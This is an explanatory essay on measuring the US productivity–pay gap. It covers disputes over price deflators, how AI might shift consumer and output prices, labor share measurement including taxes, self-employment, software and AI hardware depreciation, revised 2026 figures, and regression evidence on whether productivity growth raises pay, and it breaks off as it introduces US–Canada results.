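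The Economic Policy Institute's 2021 figures show how much it matters to use the same prices for pay and productivity. From 1979 to 2019, average pay rose 48.4 percent in consumer prices, while net productivity rose 59.7 percent in consumer prices and 72.0 percent in output prices. If both are measured in the same prices, average pay ends about 7 percent behind productivity. The gap is the same with either set of prices because switching from consumer to output prices raises pay and productivity by the same proportion. With pay in consumer prices and productivity in output prices, pay ends about 14 percent behind.

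Using the same price index for pay and productivity therefore removes the price effect from the gap between them, whichever index is used. The choice of index still affects how much each appears to have grown, so EPI's use of consumer prices for both is a better guide to living standards than Sherk's use of output prices.

### How much of the price gap is real

Part of the difference between the CPI and output prices comes from how statisticians build the indexes. The Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly publish a reconciliation of the CPI with the PCE. According to Sherk's summary of it, the CPI rose 2.20 percent a year from 2002 to 2015 and the PCE 1.91 percent, a difference of 0.29 points. The CPI's formula added 0.17 points to the difference and its weights 0.46, while the PCE's wider coverage reduced it by 0.35.

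In 2015 the Economic Policy Institute defended the CPI by arguing that the PCE rises more slowly partly because it covers things households don't pay for, such as employer-paid health care and computers that nonprofits buy. But in the reconciliation, nonprofits and health care paid for by third parties made the PCE rise 0.18 points a year faster, so removing them would lower PCE inflation and make measured pay growth even higher.

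EPI also estimated that the formula explains about a third of the difference between the CPI and the PCE, while Sherk put it at about three-fifths. Neither fraction is very informative, because by Sherk's method the weights would explain about 160 percent of the difference, with coverage offsetting part of their effect.

In reply to Sherk, Bivens called the PCE a "reasonable choice" but denied that using the CPI was a mistake, noting that the government uses it to adjust Social Security payments and tax brackets. He said EPI would prefer a chained CPI but that the series did not go back far enough. EPI has since solved this by joining the chained CPI from 2000 onward to older versions of the CPI for earlier years, so its measure accounts for shoppers switching between goods only from 2000.

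The choice matters less for EPI's gap than it once did. If the index still overstates the rise in consumer prices since 1979 by 10 percent, correcting it would raise typical pay growth from 33 to 46 percent and productivity growth from 96 to 116 percent. Typical pay would have grown noticeably more than the chart shows, but it would still be about 32 percent behind productivity. In *Introducing the “More Accurate Consumer Price Index”*, a paper for the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, Winship (2024) argues that researchers routinely use inferior price indexes and that federal agencies have sent them mixed signals about which to choose.

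Switching from the CPI to the PCE, a better consumer index, removes only about half of the price gap in Sherk's data. Between 1973 and 2014, the CPI rose about 10 percent more than the PCE, and the PCE rose about 10 percent more than output prices in nonfarm business. The difference between consumer prices and business output prices remains when statisticians use similar methods for both.

For the economy as a whole, Sherk finds that the PCE price index and the price index for net domestic product have risen at nearly the same rate since 1973. The two kinds of prices differ only in nonfarm business, because that sector leaves out government, nonprofits and owner-occupied housing, where measured prices rose much faster. Sherk concludes that EPI was wrong to describe the whole-economy price gap as a change in workers' terms of trade, and Bivens conceded that the gap captured other things too.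 Bivens's concession seems right for the long run, although the indexes could have diverged in both directions within those 41 years.

In recent years, how much of the gap is attributed to prices depends heavily on the sector measured. EPI's 2021 update attributes only 0.07 points a year of the whole-economy gap to prices between 2000 and 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Changes in the compensation–productivity gap* gives a much larger figure for nonfarm business, using average compensation.

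| Period | Productivity growth minus real pay growth, points a year | Part due to prices, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 1973–1990 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 1990–2000 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2000–2015 | 1.13 | 0.49 |

In the nonfarm business sector, the difference between the prices of what workers buy and what they make accounts for all or nearly all of the gap between average pay and productivity from 1973 to 2000. After 2000 it still accounts for more than two-fifths. This price difference largely disappears in data for the whole economy.

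The effect on workers depends on which prices rose. Someone who works for a private company and rents an apartment loses buying power if rents rise faster than the prices their employer charges. The national accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves, so a rise in that imaginary rent raises measured consumer prices without taking money from them. Measured prices for government and nonprofit output are also less informative, because most of that output has no market price.

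The gap between the two price measures also depends on the start date. The Economic Policy Institute's *Disconnect between productivity and typical worker's compensation, 1948–2014* reports net productivity in both kinds of prices. From 1948 to 1973, it grew 97 percent in output prices and 112 percent in consumer prices, because the things workers bought rose in price more slowly than the things they made. From 1973 to 2014, it grew 72 percent in output prices and only 55 percent in consumer prices. Measured from 1948, the two are level as late as 1998. A chart that starts in 1973 starts near the point when prices were most favorable to workers.

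About two-fifths of the shift after 1973 had happened by 1980, which fits the Economic Policy Institute's (EPI) suggestion that imported oil drove up consumer prices in the 1970s without affecting output prices. EPI's other explanation is the fall in computer prices. By 2021, though, EPI described itself as agnostic about the cause and said nobody had researched it seriously.

### How AI could move the two kinds of prices apart

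Computing is the closest precedent for AI. In 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared productivity and hourly compensation in 183 industries from 1987 to 2015, adjusting pay first with the CPI and then with the price index for each industry's own output.

| Industry | Productivity, % a year | Hourly pay by the CPI, % a year | Hourly pay by the industry's output prices, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
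| Software publishers | 11.6 | 2.2 | 9.4 |
| Computers and related equipment | 16.0 | −3.4 | 14.0 |
| Semiconductors and other components | 13.2 | 0.3 | 12.2 |
| Grocery stores | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Over 28 years, an hour of software workers' pay came to buy about 12 times as much software, but only about 1.8 times as much of what households buy. Software workers did far better than most, but most of the gain from their productivity went to customers through lower prices. Output prices rose more slowly than the CPI in 79 percent of the industries, by a median of 0.6 percentage points a year. The largest gaps between productivity and pay were in information technology, and falling prices explain most of them.

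Software firms hire in the same labor market as other employers and can't pay people in software, so none of this means they should have raised pay twelvefold. Adjusting each industry's pay by its own output prices helps in judging whether workers kept their share of revenue. But in any industry whose prices are collapsing, it gives absurd answers about whether workers became better off.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale across the whole economy during the computer boom. Between 1995 and 2000, according to the Economic Policy Institute, net productivity grew 2.13 percent a year measured in output prices and 1.65 percent measured in consumer prices, so more than a fifth of the measured gain didn't show up as extra consumer buying power. Despite this price gap, average pay rose 2.18 percent a year in consumer prices because workers' share of income was rising.

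EPI has asked why, if cheap computers reduce business costs, the savings haven't reached shoppers. The savings may have reached them and still left a gap between consumer prices and output prices. In a simple example, 90 percent of output is consumer goods, 10 percent is computers that firms buy, and computers make up a tenth of the cost of consumer goods. If the price of computers halves and firms pass on all their savings, consumer prices fall by 5 percent. Output prices fall by 9.5 percent, because they include the computers themselves. Firms with monopoly power could produce a similar gap by keeping the savings. We can't tell which happened from the two price indexes alone, so we would need evidence on profits and markups.

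AI's effect on the gap between output prices and consumer prices depends a lot on how the national accounts classify what firms buy. Software that a company uses for years counts as investment, so a fall in its price lowers the output deflator directly. A service that a company uses up while making something else, such as outside customer support, is an intermediate input, which statisticians subtract to avoid counting it twice. If AI makes customer support cheaper, economy-wide output prices fall only when the companies that buy it charge less for their own products, which would lower consumer prices too. Cheaper business services are therefore less likely than cheaper software, equipment or exports to open a gap between the two indexes.

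The two hypothetical cases below show different ways AI could change prices over ten years. In both, output per hour rises 30 percent and workers' share of output stays constant. In the first, AI lowers the price of software that firms buy, while housing, care and energy become more expensive. In the second, AI lowers the price of things households buy, such as tutoring, tax preparation and entertainment.

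| | AI cheapens what firms buy | AI cheapens what households buy |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +30% | +30% |
| Output prices | +10% | +20% |
| Consumer prices | +30% | +10% |
| Hourly pay in current dollars | +43% | +56% |
| Hourly pay adjusted with output prices | +30% | +30% |
| Hourly pay adjusted with consumer prices | +10% | +42% |

Labor receives the same fraction of output in both cases, but workers gain four times as much buying power when AI lowers the prices of what they buy. Sherk's method would show pay and productivity both rising 30 percent in each case. EPI's current method would also show no gap, but it would show both rising 10 percent in one case and 42 percent in the other, so a reader could see the difference in living standards. Only EPI's older method, which mixed the price indexes, would show a gap because of the price change.

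Recent data don't fit the pessimistic case. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary figures for the year to the third quarter of 2026, output prices in nonfarm business rose faster than consumer prices, so price changes helped workers. One year of price data is weak evidence about AI's effect, because energy costs, tariffs and interest rates can move either index by more than AI does.

Even a good average of consumer prices may not suit a typical worker. The CPI for urban consumers covers more than 90 percent of the population, but it may not match the inflation that particular groups experience, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage*. The Bureau now produces research indexes for each fifth of the income distribution. If AI mainly lowers the price of financial advice and legal work, wealthier households would get more of the savings, and a lower-paid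 renter's costs could rise faster than the CPI. Bivens argues that changing the index leaves the effect of pay inequality exactly the same size, but this holds only if everyone faces the same prices.

### Quality improvements and free services

All of these comparisons depend on statisticians being able to observe the price of a comparable product over time. AI makes this harder because much of its effect is on the quality of a service or the time the service takes.

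Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and drafts a contract in 10 hours, for $3,000. With AI, the same contract takes 5 hours and costs $1,500. If the price index tracks the hourly rate, the price hasn't changed, real output has halved along with hours, and productivity is flat. If the index tracks the price of a contract, the price has halved and productivity has doubled. The lawyer earns $300 an hour in both cases, so the choice of index alone determines whether pay has kept up with productivity or fallen far behind.

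Statisticians already seem to miss improvements of this kind in manufacturing. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) compared consumer price indexes with the producer and import price indexes that statisticians use to adjust output for inflation. In industries where technology changes quickly, the consumer indexes showed less inflation, which suggests that the producer and import indexes miss some quality improvements. They estimate that official figures understate growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, not just labor) by 1.7 percentage points in durable manufacturing.

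If output has grown faster than the official figures show, comparing pay in consumer prices with productivity in output prices understates the gap between them, because the error doesn't affect pay in consumer prices. But if AI also improves a service that households buy, such as medical advice, and the CPI misses the improvement, real pay is growing faster than the official figures show, which makes the comparison overstate the gap. The measured gap is then wrong by the difference between the two errors, and nobody knows how large that is.

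Work on AI itself is less developed. In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review for the International Center for Law & Economics, Fruits and Stout (2026) describe Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz's argument that the national accounts may understate AI's contribution when it improves quality, saves time or produces output that markets price poorly. Fruits and Stout add that these measurement limits weaken any conclusion drawn from a few years of aggregate data, so AI may have produced gains that the accounts don't show.

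Free services cause a different problem, because a price index weights each product by how much people spend on it. Suppose someone who used to pay a tax preparer $400 a year now gets an equally good return from a free chatbot, and so has $400 more to spend on other things. The tax preparer's fee hasn't changed, so the CPI and the PCE price index record no fall in prices, and official real pay stays the same. Measured output may fall, since the preparer has lost a sale.

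Free services such as chatbots can benefit workers without raising their pay. They also benefit retired people and anyone else with an internet connection, so even a perfect measure of these benefits wouldn't show that employers were sharing productivity gains. The benefits could still change how we judge the living standards of a worker whose measured pay has stagnated. Their size depends on what people would otherwise have used. A free chatbot that replaces a $400 service is worth much more than one that replaces a web search, which was already free.

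The labor share avoids these problems because it divides the dollars paid to workers by the dollars of output. The choice of price index doesn't change how much of the $1,500 goes to the lawyer in the contract example.

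## The labor share: a second test, and what has to be counted

The labor share compares pay and output in current dollars, so it avoids the dispute between EPI and Heritage over deflators. They can still disagree about what counts as pay and output, and those choices matter more now that tariffs, software and AI hardware take up more of the economy.

### Sherk's test

Sherk takes the test's logic from a passage by the economist Paul Krugman. Suppose output per worker starts at 100 and the wage at 70. If productivity then rises 30 percent while wages fall 13 percent, the worker receives about 61 out of 130, and the labor share drops by more than 20 points, from 70 percent to about 47 percent. Krugman pointed out that compensation was about 73 percent of national income in both 1977 and 1992, so pay and productivity could not have diverged that much.

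Sherk applies the same reasoning to nonfarm business, after subtracting depreciation and excluding the self-employed from both pay and income. Employees received 70.0 percent of net income in 1973 and 70.9 percent in 2008. Their share then fell by about 2 percentage points during the Great Recession and the weak recovery. Sherk concludes that employers pay workers for what they produce.

The labor share test adds little independent evidence because it repeats the calculation behind Sherk's main result. His growth figures of 78 percent for pay and 81 percent for productivity both use output prices, so dividing 1.78 by 1.81 gives the change in the labor share, a factor of 0.983. Multiplying 70.0 percent by that factor gives 68.8 percent, almost the same as the 68.9 percent that results from a 2-point fall from 70.9.

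The test rules out a falling labor share as the sole cause of the 81-point gap that EPI's 2015 method shows for nonfarm business, because the share would have had to fall from 70 percent to about 40 percent. EPI never claimed it was the sole cause, and its own breakdown attributed most of the gap to unequal pay. The labor share does not measure unequal pay, since a dollar paid to an executive counts the same as a dollar paid to a cashier.

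Sherk's data end in 2014, and the share has kept falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its own labor share for nonfarm business, which counts depreciation in output and adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their work. *Labor share of economic growth hits new low*, an S&P Global article (Scheid 2026), reports that this share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 61.7 percent in the 1990s. It was 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information, and 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau. If workers received the 2000 share of today's output, average hourly compensation would be about 21 percent higher.

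### The 2026 figures and their revisions

News reports from 2026 give several labor share figures other than 52.7 percent, mostly because the Bureau estimates each quarter more than once.

| Quarter | Estimate | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | First | 53.8% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | First | 53.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | First | 54.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Revised in June | 53.7% |
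| Second quarter of 2026 | First | 52.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Revised in September | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Revised in December | 52.7% |

Every figure in the table was a record low when it came out. Even the 54.1 percent that followed two readings of 53.8 was a record, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had raised its estimates for late 2025 in the meantime. In March, it estimated that hourly compensation in nonfarm business had grown at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025. By August, it had raised that estimate to 6.2 percent.

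The 54.1 percent figure was the first estimate for the first quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. The Bureau revised it to 53.7 percent on June 4 (Quartz, 2026). In the same release, it lowered its estimate of annualized growth in compensation per unit of output for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 4.6 percent to 2.1 percent. The fourth-quarter revision alone lowers the share by about 0.3 points. Scheid's article of June 30 still used 54.1 percent.

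The annual revision of the national accounts cannot be the explanation, because it came later. The Bureau of Economic Analysis scheduled it for September 30 (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

That annual revision does affect comparisons between the last two rows of the table, where the labor share appears to barely move between the second and third quarters of 2026. FRED's *Business Sector* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's database that incorporates the revision, shows the share falling at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in the third quarter. If nonfarm business followed the same path, its second-quarter share was a little above 53 percent, not 52.8. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows the nonfarm share falling 1.6 percent, or nearly one percentage point, over the year to the third quarter. The December release suggests a slightly larger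 fall, because it lowered the year's growth in compensation per unit of output from 2.4 to 1.8 percent.

The labor share falls when productivity and output prices together grow faster than hourly pay, and the two most recent falls had different causes. In the second quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of only 1.4 percent, but output prices rose at a rate of 7.0 percent while hourly pay rose 2.7 percent. Oil drove much of that inflation, and higher oil prices raise oil producers' revenue much faster than their payrolls, so AI is a poor explanation for the second-quarter fall. In the third quarter, inflation eased and hourly pay growth was little changed at 2.8 percent, but productivity grew at a rate of 4.9 percent, and AI could have contributed to that fall.

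Some reports instead use the share of gross domestic income that employers pay out in wages and benefits. It fell from 58 percent in 1980 to 51.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A year later it was 49.6 percent, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which noted that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income. The rest does not all go to shareholders, because the denominator includes the rent that homeowners are treated as paying themselves and everything the self-employed earn, while the numerator counts only employees' pay. Part of the past year's drop may come from the annual revision, which was made between the two estimates.

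### Taxes in the denominator

A company's output, valued at the prices customers pay, includes taxes that the company collects or pays, such as sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs. Neither workers nor owners receive that money. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, argued in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (July 2026) that economic theory requires leaving these taxes out, and that the recent jump in tariffs makes it important to do so. On his measure, the labor share in private nonfarm business fell unevenly from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022. It did not fall between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

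The adjustment takes one step. With W for compensation, Y for output and T for taxes on production and imports:

tax-adjusted share = W / (Y − T) = (W / Y) / (1 − T / Y)

Suppose a sector produces $1,000 of output and pays $80 in production taxes. Workers receive 60 percent of the remaining $920, or $552. The Bureau's method gives a labor share of 55.2 percent. Then new tariffs raise the taxes to $100 while output stays at $1,000. Workers still receive 60 percent of the remainder, now $540, so the Bureau's labor share falls to 54.0 percent. Each extra percentage point of output that goes to taxes lowers the official share by 0.6 points, even though workers and owners split the rest as before.

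Data for 2025 fit Prakken's account. The official labor share fell 1.2 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, according to the Bureau's March release, profits per unit of output did not change at nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP. Because these companies' prices were rising, profits also shrank as a share of sales, so the share going to something else, such as taxes or depreciation, must have grown.

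His data end in the first quarter of 2026, though, and the adjustment cannot explain the official share's 0.9-point fall between the first and second quarters, on the figures available in September. To account for that fall, taxes would have had to rise by 1.5 percent of the sector's output in three months, or roughly $360 billion a year. Corporate profits, which are measured after production taxes, rose by $384 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter and by another $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Those totals include banks and the foreign earnings of US companies, so they do not match nonfarm business exactly.

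Figures for nonfinancial corporations avoid that problem. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, their profits per unit of output rose 18.7 percent, while their labor costs per unit fell 0.8 percent. Suppose each $100 of their output initially consisted of $58 of compensation, $15 of profit, $18 of depreciation and interest, and $9 of production taxes. A year later, the same output would include about $57.50 of compensation and $17.80 of profit. If depreciation and interest per unit stayed the same, the labor share, excluding taxes, would have fallen from about 64 percent to about 62 percent. To keep it level, depreciation and interest per unit would have had to drop by about a sixth, which is hard to believe during a boom in data center construction. The starting amounts are invented, but the direction of the change in the labor share does not depend on them.

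So the official figures probably overstated the fall in the labor share through early 2026, but the share has fallen on either measure since then. This later fall does not by itself show that AI is replacing workers, because the second-quarter decline came mainly from higher prices, and prices can rise faster than pay without AI. Prakken nevertheless calls a declining labor share the surefire marker of AI agents replacing workers, because agents are close substitutes for some employees and are rapidly getting cheaper.

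Trelysa Long of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, extends the argument to other kinds of income. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long 2026) compares growth in several of them from the first quarter of 2015 to the first quarter of 2026.

| Income | Growth, 2015–2026 |
|---|---|
| Dividends and interest | 52% |
| Wages and salaries | 68% |
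| Taxes on production and imports | 87% |
| Rental income, including homeowners' imputed rent | 92% |
| Corporate profits after tax | 113% |
| Profits that companies kept | 168% |

Long concludes that shareholders have not been gaining at workers' expense, because the dividends and interest that people received grew more slowly than wages. But retained profits also belong to shareholders, who benefit when the company's value rises. Relative to wages, production taxes grew by about 11 percent over these years and after-tax profits by about 27 percent. Long is right that taxes explain part of the fall in the labor share, but by these numbers profits explain more. Homeowners' rent affects only the labor share of gross domestic income, because the nonfarm business sector excludes it.

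### Pay that the accounts count as profit

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that the self-employed earn as much per hour for their labor as employees do, which can lower the measured labor share. If a self-employed electrician makes $50 an hour while employees average $30, the Bureau counts $30 as labor income and $20 as capital income, a labor share of 60 percent. If the electrician's earnings then rise to $65 and employees' average pay rises to $36, the labor share of the electrician's income falls to 55 percent, even though the work is the same.

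Something like this happened across the economy. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the fall in the Bureau's published share to this way of estimating self-employment income. Sherk's test avoids the problem by excluding the self-employed.

A related problem affects people who work in companies they own. Many American businesses are S corporations, whose profits go directly onto the owners' personal tax returns. Owners pay payroll tax on their salaries but not on these profits, so a dentist or consultant with an S corporation has a reason to take a small salary and a large profit. The national accounts record that profit as capital income.

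Smith, Yagan, Zidar and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated that this relabeling explains about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017. In earlier work with tax records, they found that a firm's profit fell by about three-quarters when its owner retired or died early, which is a good reason to count much of the money as pay.

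Neither estimate explains much of the fall in 2026, because Americans change how they organize their businesses over decades, too slowly to move the share by a point in a single year. These corrections also add little to the typical worker's measured pay. They move income from profits to pay, but much of it belongs to well-paid owners, so they would shift part of the productivity–pay gap from the labor share to pay inequality. Stock pay at large companies raises the same question.

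### Software, research and worn-out machines

Until 1999, the US national accounts treated the software a company bought or wrote as a running cost, like electricity. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then began counting it as investment, did the same for research and development in 2013, and applied both changes to earlier years. The changes raised measured output without changing anyone's pay.

For example, a company sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, of which $10 goes to programmers who write software for the company's own use. Under the old rules, its output is $100 and its labor share is 60 percent. Under the new rules, the software also counts as output, valued at the $10 it cost to write, so output rises to $110. Wages are still $60, so the labor share is 54.5 percent. As companies devote a larger share of their spending to software and research, the measured labor share falls.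 Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this treatment accounts for the whole long-run decline in the US labor share.

That finding does not make the decline an error. Software that a company owns earns money for its owners in later years, and the accounts should include it. But the finding depends on the accounts' convention of assigning all of the income from the new investment to capital. Some of that income might belong to the programmers and researchers, for instance through stock.

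Subtracting depreciation undoes much of the change. If the company's software wears out or becomes obsolete as fast as the programmers replace it, depreciation is also $10 a year, so net output returns to $100 and the net labor share to 60 percent. The two corrections overlap, so their effects can't be added together. Nor can the two estimates of about a third in the previous section, which cover different sectors and years.

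In EPI's figures, subtracting depreciation lowers growth in output per hour between 1973 and 2014 by roughly 0.2 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 7 percent of output. If workers' share of net output had stayed constant, their share of gross output would have fallen by about 7 percent, for example from 62 to 57.5 percent. The effect in current dollars was probably smaller, because equipment prices fell relative to other prices.

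AI makes both choices matter more because its capital wears out quickly. A $1,000 investment in a building that lasts 40 years loses about $25 of value a year, while a $1,000 chip that lasts five years loses $200. An owner who rents out the chip has to take in $200 a year before making any profit. When AI companies' sales grow to cover that cost, gross output rises by an amount that goes to neither workers nor profits.

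The invented economy below adds AI hardware in this way.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gross output | $100 | $110 |
| Depreciation | $15 | $22 |
| Compensation | $55 | $57 |
| Gross labor share | 55% | 51.8% |
| Net labor share | 64.7% | 64.8% |

Most of the extra output goes to replacing chips, and workers and owners divide the net gain almost exactly as they divided income before. The gross labor share still falls by more than 3 points, so someone who looked only at that share would wrongly conclude that owners had taken most of the gains from AI.

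The amounts are still modest but growing fast. Roytburg (2026) reports in the Fortune article *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* that US net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. If those machines last five years, a single year's imports will add about $90 billion to annual depreciation, or 0.4 percent of nonfarm business output. If the sales they generate cover that cost, the gross labor share falls by about 0.2 points. Five years of imports at that pace would lower it by about one point. If the machines last only three years, the effect would reach the same size in three years.

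If AI companies have instead bought more chips than they can profitably use, sales will not cover the depreciation, and profits after depreciation will fall. The net labor share would then rise even though nobody had received a raise.

Both versions depend on statisticians accurately estimating how long a chip lasts. If they assume five years and chips actually last three, they understate depreciation by about $60 billion a year for each year's imports, which makes net output look too high and the net labor share too low.

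AI models raise the same problem as software. If a company spends $1 billion to train a model, most of it on computing power, and the accounts treat that as investment, output rises by $1 billion and pay rises by much less. A better model may replace it within a year or so, and depreciation then cancels most of the increase in net output. For a fast-moving technology, the net share better shows how workers and owners divide the gains, provided the depreciation estimates are reasonable. The gross share is easier to measure and is published every quarter, so headlines use it.

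### How much of the fall came before AI

The labor share was already low when companies began using generative AI. It averaged 55.5 percent from 2020 to mid-2026, according to Scheid, and was 55.3 percent in early 2025. About three-quarters of the fall since 2000 had happened by then.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay also largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, to capital spending and to companies hiring less after overstaffing during the pandemic. "Productivity growth protects margins, not income," he wrote in September 2026. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in fewer firms.

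Productivity data mostly support Daco. Since the end of 2019, output per hour in nonfarm business has grown 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but about the same as the average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which does look like a break with the past. That figure came out after his comments, and a single year at that pace could reflect AI, cost cutting or a rebound in demand.

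Daco's claim is a forecaster's judgment, not an estimate of how much each cause contributed, and other economists weigh the causes differently. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, told Scheid that heavy investment in AI is shifting returns toward capital and that the labor share could keep setting record lows.

A New York Fed study (2026) is more useful here because it compares industries. It found that during the fall since the pandemic, the labor share moved with the business cycle much as it had in earlier falls, and shifts of activity between industries played a similar part. Richard Audoly, one of the study's economists, said that the labor share seems to be coming down in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall should be larger where companies use it most. Testing this requires data on individual industries and firms, and the study came out before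 the large falls of the second and third quarters.

Daco also compares the present with the 1990s. A few technology companies captured the early gains from the internet, then cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose. The labor share at the start of 2000 was above its average for the previous decade. He doesn't expect the same to happen automatically with AI, which needs far more capital. He also sees no reason for the labor share to stop falling at 50 percent while gains remain concentrated in a few firms. Average pay can still rise if productivity grows faster than the labor share shrinks.

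## Does faster productivity growth still raise pay? Evidence from regressions over time

Average pay can rise while the labor share falls, so a widening gap between productivity and pay doesn't show whether faster productivity growth still helps workers. Greenspon and colleagues compare pay to the water in a bucket and productivity growth to a hose that fills it. The hose has been running for forty years, but the water has barely risen. If the hose leaks, little of the productivity growth reaches pay, and faster growth would do little to help. If the bucket leaks, other forces are pulling pay down, and faster productivity growth would still raise pay or at least slow its fall. To distinguish the two cases, we have to look at what happens to pay when productivity growth speeds up or slows down.

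### How the regression works

Stansbury and Summers did this by comparing growth rates instead of levels. Their main equation is:

pay growth = α + β × productivity growth + γ × unemployment + δ × unemployment a year earlier + error

If β is 1, an extra percentage point of productivity growth goes with an extra point of pay growth, which they call strong linkage. If β is 0, pay doesn't respond, which they call strong delinkage. The constant α picks up any steady influence on pay unrelated to productivity, such as a long decline in union membership.

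Every variable is a three-year average, because employers change pay infrequently and may need time to see whether a rise in output per hour will last. The equation includes unemployment because workers have less bargaining power when jobs are scarce. Recessions can also change productivity, for instance if employers lay off their least productive workers first.

Stansbury and Summers used net productivity for the whole economy and took their median and production-worker pay series from EPI, so the two sides did not disagree about the data. They repeated the regressions with other price indexes and with nonfarm business productivity, and the results changed little.

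### Results for 1973 to 2016

An extra point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median and average compensation, and with 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and nonsupervisory workers. Those ranges cover several versions of the regression, including some with a time trend, some without unemployment and some with longer or shorter averages. The main version gave these figures:

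| Pay measure | β | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average compensation | 0.74 | 0.46 to 1.02 |
| Median compensation | 0.73 | 0.41 to 1.05 |
| Production and nonsupervisory compensation | 0.53 | 0.15 to 0.91 |

All three intervals exclude zero, which is good evidence against a complete break between productivity and pay. The intervals for average and median pay include 1, but they are so wide that this is only weak evidence that pay rises point for point with productivity. The median worker might have received all of an extra point of productivity growth or less than half of it. The 41 annual observations overlap, so they contain only about 14 separate three-year periods.

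The median result also depends on EPI's assumption that typical workers' benefits kept pace with everyone else's. When Stansbury and Summers used the median wage alone, β fell to 0.60 and they could reject a value of 1. They think wage data understate the link between productivity and pay, because benefits probably grow with productivity too. But the extra 0.13 from including benefits is right only if EPI's assumption holds.

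The coefficients for wages at other points in the distribution show no clear pattern. The coefficient is 0.69 at the 20th percentile, 0.18 at the 30th and 0.37 at the 40th. Much of this variation is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason why productivity growth would help workers at the 20th percentile nearly four times as much as those paid slightly more.

Stansbury and Summers also calculate that median and average pay would have been about 41 percent higher if productivity had grown after 1973 at the previous quarter century's rate of 2.7 percent a year instead of 1.3. (Compounding a coefficient of 0.73 over the whole period gives a little over 50 percent.) Keeping the 1973 ratio of average to median pay would have raised median pay by about 33 percent, and keeping the 1973 labor share would have raised it by 4 to 8 percent. By these estimates, slow growth reduced median pay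 about as much as rising inequality did. The calculation applies a relationship estimated from changes over a few years to a period of more than four decades, so it is a rough guide at best.

### Did technology cause the gap?

Many explanations of the gap between productivity and pay attribute it to technology, for example to computers replacing routine work or raising graduates' pay. Stansbury and Summers reasoned that if technology was the main cause, the gap should widen faster when productivity grows faster. Over broad periods of US history, the gap has instead widened faster when productivity grew more slowly.

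| Change, % a year | 1950–1973 | 1973–1996 | 1996–2003 | 2003–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.58 | +1.16 | +2.33 | +1.15 |
| Labor share | +0.10 | −0.26 | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| Ratio of average to median pay | no data | +0.71 | +0.39 | +0.92 |

During the computer boom of 1996 to 2003, the labor share rose and pay inequality grew more slowly than in the years before or after. In regressions on the shorter swings, productivity growth had no significant link with the ratio of average to median pay. It also had no significant link with the labor share over the whole postwar period or since 1973.

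The years since 2000 are an exception. In that period, the labor share fell 0.43 percent faster for each extra point of productivity growth. Some of that is automatic, because an unexpected jump in productivity raises a firm's income before it next adjusts pay. With five-year averages, which give pay more time to catch up, the figure shrinks to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

Stansbury and Summers also tested the theory that firms replaced workers as equipment became cheaper, which is the older theory closest to today's fears about AI. They found no long-run relationship between equipment prices and the labor share. After 2000, the labor share tended to rise when equipment became cheaper.

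The test of pay inequality adds less than it seems to, because the coefficient for the ratio of average to median pay must equal the coefficient for average pay minus the one for median pay. That difference is 0.74 minus 0.73, or about 0.01. The same subtraction for production and nonsupervisory workers gives 0.21, meaning that average pay pulled further ahead of theirs when productivity sped up. The estimates are too imprecise for much confidence in that number, but whether faster growth widened inequality still depends on which group we treat as typical workers. The test could also miss a technology that takes decades to shift income away from workers.

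### The United States and Canada up to 2019

Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers extended the US data to 2019 and ran the same regressions for Canada. The coefficients below use each country's chained consumer price index. The longer period starts in 1973 for the United States and 1976 for Canada.

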